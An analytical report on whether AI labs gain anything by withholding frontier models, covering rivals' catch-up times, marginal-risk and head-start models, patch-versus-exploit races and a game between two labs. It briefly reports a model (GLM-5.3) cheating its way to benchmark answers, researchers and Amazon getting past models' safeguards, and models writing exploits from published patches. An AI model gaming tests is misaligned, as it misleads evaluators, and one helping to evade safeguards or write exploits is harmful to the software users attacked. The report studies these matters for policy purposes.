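OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on some published tests in 16 days. The long waits after AT&T, Kodak and Xerox shelved their inventions had causes that AI labs cannot reproduce. AT&T controlled the telephone network, and electronics had to get cheaper for years before many people could afford Kodak's and Xerox's inventions.

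Patents let AT&T shelve wireless telephony without much fear of competition. They also make pre-emption work, because the firm that patents a technology first can shut the others out. A lab has no such protection, since neither withholding a model nor releasing it stops a rival from training its own. Suppose that a lab has already paid for its model, that releasing it earns 130 if no rival follows and 90 if one does, and that the old model earns 100 or 40 in the same two situations. Withholding then costs the lab 30 without a rival and 50 with one. If releasing first could have kept the rival out, withholding would have cost as much as 90.

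In most industries, firms typically lack strong patents. Scherer (2015), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, cites a survey in which 25 British companies said they would cut research spending by only 8% on average if they had to license all their patents at reasonable rates. Another survey found that about 14% of the inventions American companies introduced would not have been developed without patents. Firms relied more on being first than on patents, because imitators need time to catch up, customers associate the product with the company that introduced it, and costs fall with experience.

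A lab that withholds its model gives up some of these advantages and may hand them to a rival, as ChatGPT's fame suggests, but it keeps others, including its secrets, for longer. Gillette began selling stainless steel blades after Wilkinson, Schick and American Safety Razor and still came out ahead, because it had wide distribution in shops and the best-known name, and because Wilkinson was more interested in selling garden tools. An AI lab with a large customer base has something like Gillette's distribution and name, but its main competitors want the same customers and are spending tens of billions of dollars to serve them.

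## How soon rivals and open-weight developers reach the same level

Almost every factor in a lab's decision to withhold a model depends on catch-up time, the time one developer takes to match another's capability. Published estimates range from about two weeks to ten months. Much of that spread comes from how people measure the gap and which rival they consider.

### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of the gap match models by their test scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the day the first closed model that scored at least as high went on sale, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight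 model and the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

A gap measured this way is shortest on the day an open-weight model launches, then grows by one day each day until the next open-weight release. At launch, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

Measuring a lead by how long open models take to match a closed model's score can also hide its size, because a new closed model may pass the best open model's score by a wide margin on its first day. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, on Epoch AI's general index. But according to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace it takes almost seven months to gain eight points.

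A second method converts a difference in ability into time. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models had been doubling that length every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, so the open models were about 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4, months behind.

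Task-specific tests measure one ability instead of averaging many. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some needing ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

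The best open-weight model in that test was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Other evaluations measured it differently. The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's general index. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models across several fields. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* looked for the first open model that programmers found as useful as Opus 4.5 had been in Claude Code.

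| Yardstick | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, by score | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Usefulness as a programming agent | Opus 4.5 | 6.8 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The gap tends to be longer for work that takes many steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap varied even more than GLM-5.2's, from 2.2 months on the general index to five months on AISI's short tasks and eight months in an assessment by CAISI (2026).

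Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months on eight with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but closed labs can do this too, so it explains the difference only if open-weight developers do it more.

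Trends in these figures are even less reliable than the figures themselves. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's general index, which reached zero on 3 December. He didn't believe this result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December Raschka's gap was 93 days.

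A lab that fears losing ordinary customers should probably use the general figures of three or four months. One that fears hackers should use the hacking tests, where the most recent estimate is longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar gap outside hacking, of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

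### The leading closed labs and Kimi K3

The leading closed labs overtake one another too often for a single figure to describe the gap between them. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 in March 2025, after o1 had led for three and a half months, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later. A closed lab should therefore expect a rival to release a comparable system within a few weeks to a few months.

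In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to joining this group. According to Taboga, it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index, tying Opus 4.8 for third place, and only Fable 5 beat it on a test of long office projects. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

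K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On AISI's simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

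Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted K3 with Dario Amodei's remark in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. The tests, published a few days later, supported Amodei's estimate more than that comparison suggested. K3 also ran at less than half the speed of Fable 5, and Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all. A model that matches a lab's product on a benchmark may take time to replace it in the market.

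### The gap to models nobody can buy

All of these estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale, but Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Ergo matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on his index after 175 days. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, its first model of the same class, 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale, and its staff had been using it for at least six weeks before the announcement. If Mythos Preview was already close to Fable 5's score, Ergo was more than nine months behind what Anthropic had, rather than about six.

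Withholding a model makes rivals look closer than they are, because they are measured against a public frontier that would otherwise be more advanced. A lab estimating its lead should count from the day it finished its model, and should allow for models that rivals have finished but not published. Zhipu, for example, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld its weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

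### Did rivals match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview covered two skills, finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Other developers caught up on the two skills at different speeds.

Rivals and open-weight developers may not have been far behind Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws to begin with. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws disclosed across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect heavy spending as well as a better model. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

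AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This is a much easier test than the one Mythos Preview passed, because the testers already knew which flaws they were looking for. A real search covers a large body of code, nearly all of it sound. Suppose that one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and that a model flags 95% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms for every real flaw, and somebody has to check each one. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could test whether a flaw was real by trying to write an exploit. Recognising a flaw is also no evidence that a model can exploit it.

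The case of curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data, supports the sceptics better. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left because so many people had checked it, which is unlikely to be true of most software.

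OpenAI's 16 days is the right figure for ordinary programming but not for exploit writing, the skill that worried Anthropic most. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal in April because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because both models were close to the highest achievable score on several of the older benchmarks.

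In late June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Only customers OpenAI had vetted could use it.

That same week Uren (2026) argued on the website Lawfare that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. This was premature, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, and K3 scored 32% a month later.

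GLM-5.3 came much closer. Zhipu had trained it on hacking tasks, whereas Mythos Preview's skill came from general training. According to Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. The CyberGym result means little because Epoch AI considers that benchmark nearly saturated, but the ExploitBench scores show a clear gap in exploit writing.

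Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its head start was worth having. But Lambert (2026), who thinks people exaggerate the danger of open models, also judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold.

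Two other tests qualify that judgement. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of Firefox. It built a working exploit for each at a cost of roughly $1,000, and a user only had to visit a web page to be attacked. It worked from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, which in effect revealed where the flaws were. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but cheated on some answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Some of its benchmark scores may therefore be too high.

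GLM-5.3 is a partial match for Mythos Preview. Anyone could download it less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about six months after Anthropic's staff began using that model.

### Routes to a comparable system

Rivals can get to the same level in several ways, and withholding a model blocks few of them.

The most obvious way for rivals to reach the same level is to build a comparable model themselves. The simplest explanation for Zhipu's results, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models since 2021. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* likewise credits Moonshot with scaling up known methods. A lab's decision not to sell a model has no effect on this work.

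Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it and shuts out people who buy access through intermediaries or false accounts. How much this helps the lab depends on how good distilled copies are. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM 5.1. Either way, withholding protects only the withheld model, and a rival can still distil the lab's older products or another lab's new one.

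Theft gives a rival the model itself immediately, and withholding the model does not protect against theft and may even encourage it. In Commey's model, adversaries put more effort into getting a capability the more they value it, and an AI model they cannot rent is worth more to steal.

Methods spread between companies through published research and through staff who change jobs. A lab can stop publishing, and some largely have, but that is a separate decision from whether to sell a model. A lab has less control over whether its staff leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Withholding a model can also drive away the people who know how to build it. Two of LaMDA's engineers left Google when it would not release their chatbot.

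The last way rivals catch up is by learning that something can be done. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before answering, but hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a model that matched it 130 days later. Once a rival knows an approach works, it can spend heavily on it without fearing that it will fail. Anthropic gave competitors the same kind of hint when it announced that ordinary training in coding and reasoning had produced a model with expert hacking skills. A lab can avoid giving such hints only by keeping quiet about the model, but then it cannot use the model's results to impress investors or warn software maintainers.

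### The chance of still being alone

If comparable systems arrive at a constant rate, and the average wait for one is *L* months, the chance that the lab is still alone after *t* months is

*P* = e^(−*t*/*L*)

If the first rival takes three months on average to reach the same level, a lab that withholds its model for two months has a 51% chance of still being alone at that level when the two months end. If the average is seven months, the chance is 75%. Averages of three and seven months are close to the current gaps for open-weight models in general ability and in hacking.

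The rates at which different rivals catch up by different routes add together. Commey's model also adds these rates, to compare how release policies affect the public. If three independent rivals would each take six months on average, the first would take only two months on average, and the chance that none has caught up after two months is 37%. A lab that looks only at the gap to its closest competitor will therefore overestimate its lead.

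The same rule can be used to estimate how much closing a route would delay rivals. If a route supplies a share *s* of the arrival rate, closing it lengthens the average wait from *L* to *L*/(1 − *s*). If distillation supplies a third, closing it lengthens a three-month average wait to 4.5 months and raises the chance that the lab is still alone after two months from 51% to 64%. If it supplies two thirds, the wait becomes nine months and the chance 80%. Washington's view that distillation is the main reason for China's progress fits the second case better. Both calculations assume that withholding the model closes the route completely, which it cannot do while other labs sell strong models.

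The constant rate is a convenient assumption, but it probably describes open-weight developers poorly. With a three-month average, it implies a 28% chance of a match within the first month. Among the open-weight launches that Raschka describes, the shortest gap between a closed model and the launch that matched it was 64 days. If every rival needs at least two months and then takes one more on average, the mean wait is still three months, but no rival will match the model during the first two months that a lab withholds it. An early match is much more plausible from closed rivals, because they may have finished a similar model before the lab announces its own, as OpenAI probably had with GPT-5.5.

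Rivals' progress is correlated because they buy the same chips and read the same papers, so several of them may reach a capability in the same month. A lab is therefore more likely to remain the only one with that capability for a while than the sum of its rivals' separate catch-up rates suggests, but also more likely to lose its lead to several competitors at once.

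## Whether withholding still prevents harm once others can release

OpenAI came close to Claude Mythos Preview on some tests within 16 days, and in under five months Zhipu published a model that partly matched it and that anyone could download. Withholding a model can look pointless when comparable systems arrive that quickly, because people who want to do harm will use another model while honest users go without the lab's.

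This argument rests on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. Suppose criminals do $100 million of damage a year with existing tools and would do $130 million with a new model. The marginal risk is $30 million a year. If a rival will release an equally capable model a month later, the lab's release adds only one month of that extra damage, or $2.5 million. If the rival has already released one, the lab's release adds nothing.

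Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for assessing open-weight models this way. They found too little research to measure the marginal risk in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds minimal risk if its capabilities are already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

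Small marginal risks can also add up. If ten labs in turn each release a model that raises the damage by 10%, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the damage is then about 2.6 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then measure each release against that fixed limit.

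The argument also assumes that everyone who might misuse a model would wait equally long for a substitute. A foreign intelligence agency may get one within weeks, while a petty criminal waits until somebody publishes one that is easy to use. Two papers from 2026 model the consequences of this difference. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines which groups have to wait, and the second paper examines how long the wait should be.

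### Who has to wait

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and many of them have little money.

The lab chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it and how. Under a defenders-first policy, it gives chosen defenders the model immediately and publishes the weights after a set period. Under the other two, it publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but Commey assumes that the safeguards still deter many casual users.

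While access is controlled, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* a year and defenders at a rate of *δ*. The discounted time that attackers spend with a substitute is then

*λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the discount rate. The formula for defenders is the same with *δ* in place of *λ*. Since the value rises with the rate, restriction gives attackers more access time than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. With Commey's illustrative rates, attackers wait a little over a year on average and defenders about 17 months, so attackers come out about two discounted months ahead.

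Releasing a model gives a new capability only to people who would otherwise still lack a substitute. At the same illustrative rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then adds more to the defenders. Attackers gain more if defenders get substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders wait eight months, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because few of them would have found a substitute.

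Nobody has measured either rate. Commey adds up the rates for all the routes a group can use, which helps show why the two groups' rates could differ. Attackers and defenders can download a rival's open-weight model on the same day, so it raises both rates equally, except that some cannot afford the chips to run it. Attackers can also gain access through theft, false accounts and resale, while defenders can use the labs' vetted programmes. A lab that quickly admits thousands of defenders could therefore give them more access time than attackers without publishing anything.

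### When open release is better

Having less access time than attackers does not make defenders better off with an open release, because opportunistic attackers would get the model too. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the speed at which sophisticated attackers must find substitutes before open release beats controlled access. Let *h* be the harm they would do each year with the model. Let *g* be the yearly value of everything else that release changes: the benefits to ordinary users and the attacks that extra defenders would stop, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Commey's threshold then simplifies to

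*λ*\* = *ρ*(*h*/*g* − 1)

When *h* is 100 and *g* is 40, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so open release is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about 1.9 years on average. If *g* is only 10, they would have to find one within about four months for open release to be better.

There is no threshold when *g* is larger than *h*, because open release is then better even if sophisticated attackers never find a substitute. There is also no threshold when *g* is zero or negative, because opportunistic misuse and the drawbacks of irreversible release then outweigh the benefits by themselves. Controlled access is better in that case, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. So withholding can still be worthwhile when a hostile government already has a comparable system, if it keeps the model from many less capable criminals.

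Commey then compared all four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large capability gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He tested 2,048 settings spread evenly over plausible ranges for thirteen inputs, including the two groups' speeds, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness, and repeated the comparison with wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

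| Policy | Reference ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each setting is. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen: controlled access is best in almost a third of the settings when the ranges are wide and in only 7.7% when they are narrow. The patterns within the reference ranges are more useful. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of settings where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% where they were fastest. It was best in 2.5% of settings with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. In this model, the amount of opportunistic misuse matters more than how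 soon sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

### The odds of a useful head start

A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers get a substitute and before the lab releases the model. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of *μ* a year and the lab waits *τ* years. Commey shows that the chance of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, while attackers find a substitute in an average of three months. A one-year head start has an 11% chance of success. Extending the head start indefinitely barely helps, because attackers will usually find a substitute before defenders finish.

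The formula gives better odds for a model like Mythos Preview. The table assumes that attackers wait five months on average for a substitute, roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement and the day anyone could download GLM-5.3. The first row uses Anthropic's figure of two weeks for maintainers to patch a serious flaw the model found. The second uses 63 days, the software industry's average for fixing a known flaw, which *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes from the security firm Edgescan. The third uses Commey's illustrative rate.

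| Average time defenders need | 9-week head start | 24-week head start | One-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| 63 days | 54% | 69% | 71% |
| 4.8 months | 29% | 46% | 51% |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks. Waiting another 15 weeks would have raised the chance for an average software company from 54% to 69%. Cutting its repair time from 63 days to two weeks would have raised it to 91% with no extra delay. The first row is optimistic because Anthropic's average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched and leaves out the time users take to install the patch.

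### How long the lab should wait

Landolt and colleagues model the choice of delay as a two-stage game. First the lab announces how many weeks it will give the new model to defenders alone. Then a defender and an attacker race over one or more software flaws, each choosing its best action every week for 48 weeks. The lab works out how the race will end for each possible delay and chooses the delay with the best result after subtracting a fixed cost for each week of delay.

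The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all are protected after about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by studying what the patch repairs. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, depending on the player's model. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

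A better model can hurt the defender when both sides get it, and adding up the average time for each step shows why. The figures below use the paper's rates for Mythos Preview and for Opus 4.6, the model on sale before it.

| Model each side has | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the attacker's exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
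| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides have Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves almost five. When only the defender has it, the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready. The defender benefits from having a more capable model than the attacker, and giving both sides a better model does not help.

The full game gives the same result. As both sides moved together through five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's losses hardly changed, falling from 13.8 to 13.2. One unit is the damage a single flaw does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.5. Withholding the model from both sides also gives the defender no advantage over the attacker,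 so in this game keeping a model entirely private protects defenders less than giving it to them first.

The best delay for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when the two sides raced over two flaws and 12 weeks when they raced over one. Landolt and colleagues also varied the rates at random within their estimated ranges, and giving defenders early access remained the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview.

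Anthropic waited 63 days, which by coincidence is also the industry's average repair time. By the game's measure, that was more than three months too short, but in the game, release gives the attacker the full model, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters. If the filters had worked perfectly, attackers would have stayed a generation behind until Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about 20 weeks after the announcement. Amazon's researchers soon got around the filters, so the actual head start was between nine and 20 weeks and varied by attacker.

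### Weaknesses in the two models

Landolt and colleagues' game has no rival developers, and they leave competition between labs to future work. In the game, the lab can withhold its model for 24 weeks and be sure that the attacker will have nothing better in the meantime. If rivals take seven months on average to reach the same level, a lab has only a 45% chance of still being alone after 24 weeks. If they take three months, the chance is 16%. Once a comparable system without effective safeguards is public, each further week of delay costs the lab money and gives defenders almost no benefit.

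Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what delay costs a lab. They tried a range of values and settled on a weekly cost equal to one twentieth of the damage one unpatched flaw does in a week. At that value, the best choice is neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait. This report's earlier illustrative estimates put Anthropic's lost revenue between $80 million and $1.2 billion over the nine weeks. For one twentieth to be the right ratio, a single unpatched flaw would have to do between $180 million and $2.7 billion of damage a week, which few flaws do. But the game includes only two flaws and Mythos Preview found thousands, so the total damage at stake could still justify the delay.

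The lab in the game also counts the defender's losses in full, but a real lab bears only the share *χ* of them. If that share is a tenth, each week of delay counts ten times as much relative to the harm it prevents, so the lab will prefer a shorter delay than is best for everyone.

The success rates in the game are guesses by a language model. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert, gave it benchmark results to read, and averaged its answers. For every generation of model, its average answers gave writing and testing a patch a higher chance of success in a given week than writing an exploit. Two of the same researchers also worked on *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which measured these skills directly on flaws that were not public. AI models did better at repair than at attack in two of five software environments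 and worse in three. In 92 of 524 tests, a different exploit still got through after a patch had stopped the first one. Every patch in the game works, so real defenders probably need more time than the game suggests.

Commey says the inputs are illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how many attackers would act only if a model were easy to get. A more basic problem is that Commey's model assumes casual criminals never benefit from a rival's release. As long as the lab keeps control, their misuse stays at 4% of the level it would reach if the lab published the weights with minimal restrictions. That assumption was reasonable before GLM-5.3, but once anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills, casual criminals can too. Withholding then prevents less misuse, and release helps defenders less because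 they can download the same model, so the decision comes to matter less to the public than to the lab.

Commey also counts two very different choices as controlled access, selling a model to everyone through a filtered API and limiting it to 50 partners. Both keep the weights on the lab's servers, but for a closed lab, the choice between them is usually the one that matters.

### What the Mythos head start achieved

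*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence about a real head start. It covers about 177,000 software flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026, and compares 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using it. The comparison separates the effect of access from changes that affected the whole industry.

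Compared with the Chinese firms, organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix those that outsiders or staff reported. They disclosed about two and a half times as many of the most damaging flaws. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, found fewer in these organisations' software and moved to other companies' code. So the head start probably improved some software that Mythos Preview never examined.

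Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds because the organisations disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk's results are good evidence that publishing thousands of extra flaws did not help attackers, but much weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Some of the benefit may come later, when attackers with stronger models search the same code and find less to exploit.

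Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches. The Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random; they are large American organisations, many of which make software that other companies depend on.

By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to volunteers who maintain free software, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own software without having to persuade a volunteer.

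By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in free software, and maintainers had released patches for 629 (12%). Its models had found about 33,000 more possible flaws that it had not yet reported, mostly because people have to check them first.

Critics read these numbers as a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that 217 was only the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The company's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also pointed out that outsiders cannot count the flaws that partner companies fixed in their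 own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search for them, so neither is neutral. Even by the higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws in free software were still open two months after GLM-5.3 was released for anyone to download.

### What a short delay cannot do

In a few months, a large company can search its own code and fix the worst flaws it finds. A lab can also improve its safeguards in that time, though the schedule can be tight. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and it released Fable 5 eighteen days later.

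The same few months do little for a small hospital that runs old software and installs updates once a year. A head start may even leave it worse off for a while, because attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was and use that against anyone who has not installed it. In Landolt and colleagues' game, up to 54% of exploits came from studying patches when users were slow to install them. GLM-5.3 also exploited Firefox by studying Mozilla's published patches.

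Delay also helps less when there is nothing to patch. OpenAI used the months before it released GPT-2 in full to study how to detect machine-written text, which was useful preparation but did not fix any weakness spammers relied on. No patch can keep people from being fooled by a convincing fake photograph, and a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. For harms like these, withholding a model for two months postpones the damage by at most two months, and by less if a rival releases first.

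## Why restraint by one lab tends to break down

The head start a lab gets from withholding a model ends when another developer releases a comparable one. A lab's decision to withhold therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and economists analyse such decisions as games.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, have each finished an equally strong and somewhat dangerous model. Each must decide whether to release its model without knowing the other's choice. A lab's payoff is its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. The numbers are illustrative, and Lab A's payoff comes first in each pair.

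| | Lab B withholds | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing, because it wins B's customers, and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by withholding. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had withheld. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the labs in July.

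Now suppose the model would do enough harm to hurt the lab that releases it, through lawsuits, new regulation or a disaster that damages the whole industry. The payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Lab B withholds | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to withhold if B withholds, but still prefers to release if B releases. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual release, and which one results depends on how much the labs trust each other. If A thinks B will withhold with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from withholding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from releasing, so it should withhold only if *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

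If a lab that releases alone gets a payoff of *x*, A does better by withholding only when *p*, the probability that B also withholds, is greater than 1/(4 − *x*). A must therefore be at least 83% sure that B will withhold if *x* is 2.8, but only about 33% sure if *x* is 1.

### Labs disagree about which game they are in

The two tables differ only in how much harm a lab expects to bear if it releases alone. Labs judge that harm differently. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether models with strong hacking skills were safe to sell widely.

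A lab that believes the first table is correct will release its model regardless of what its rival does. A lab that believes the second is correct should still release if it thinks its rival more likely than not believes the first. This second lab may be right about the danger and willing to hold back, yet have no good reason to do so alone.

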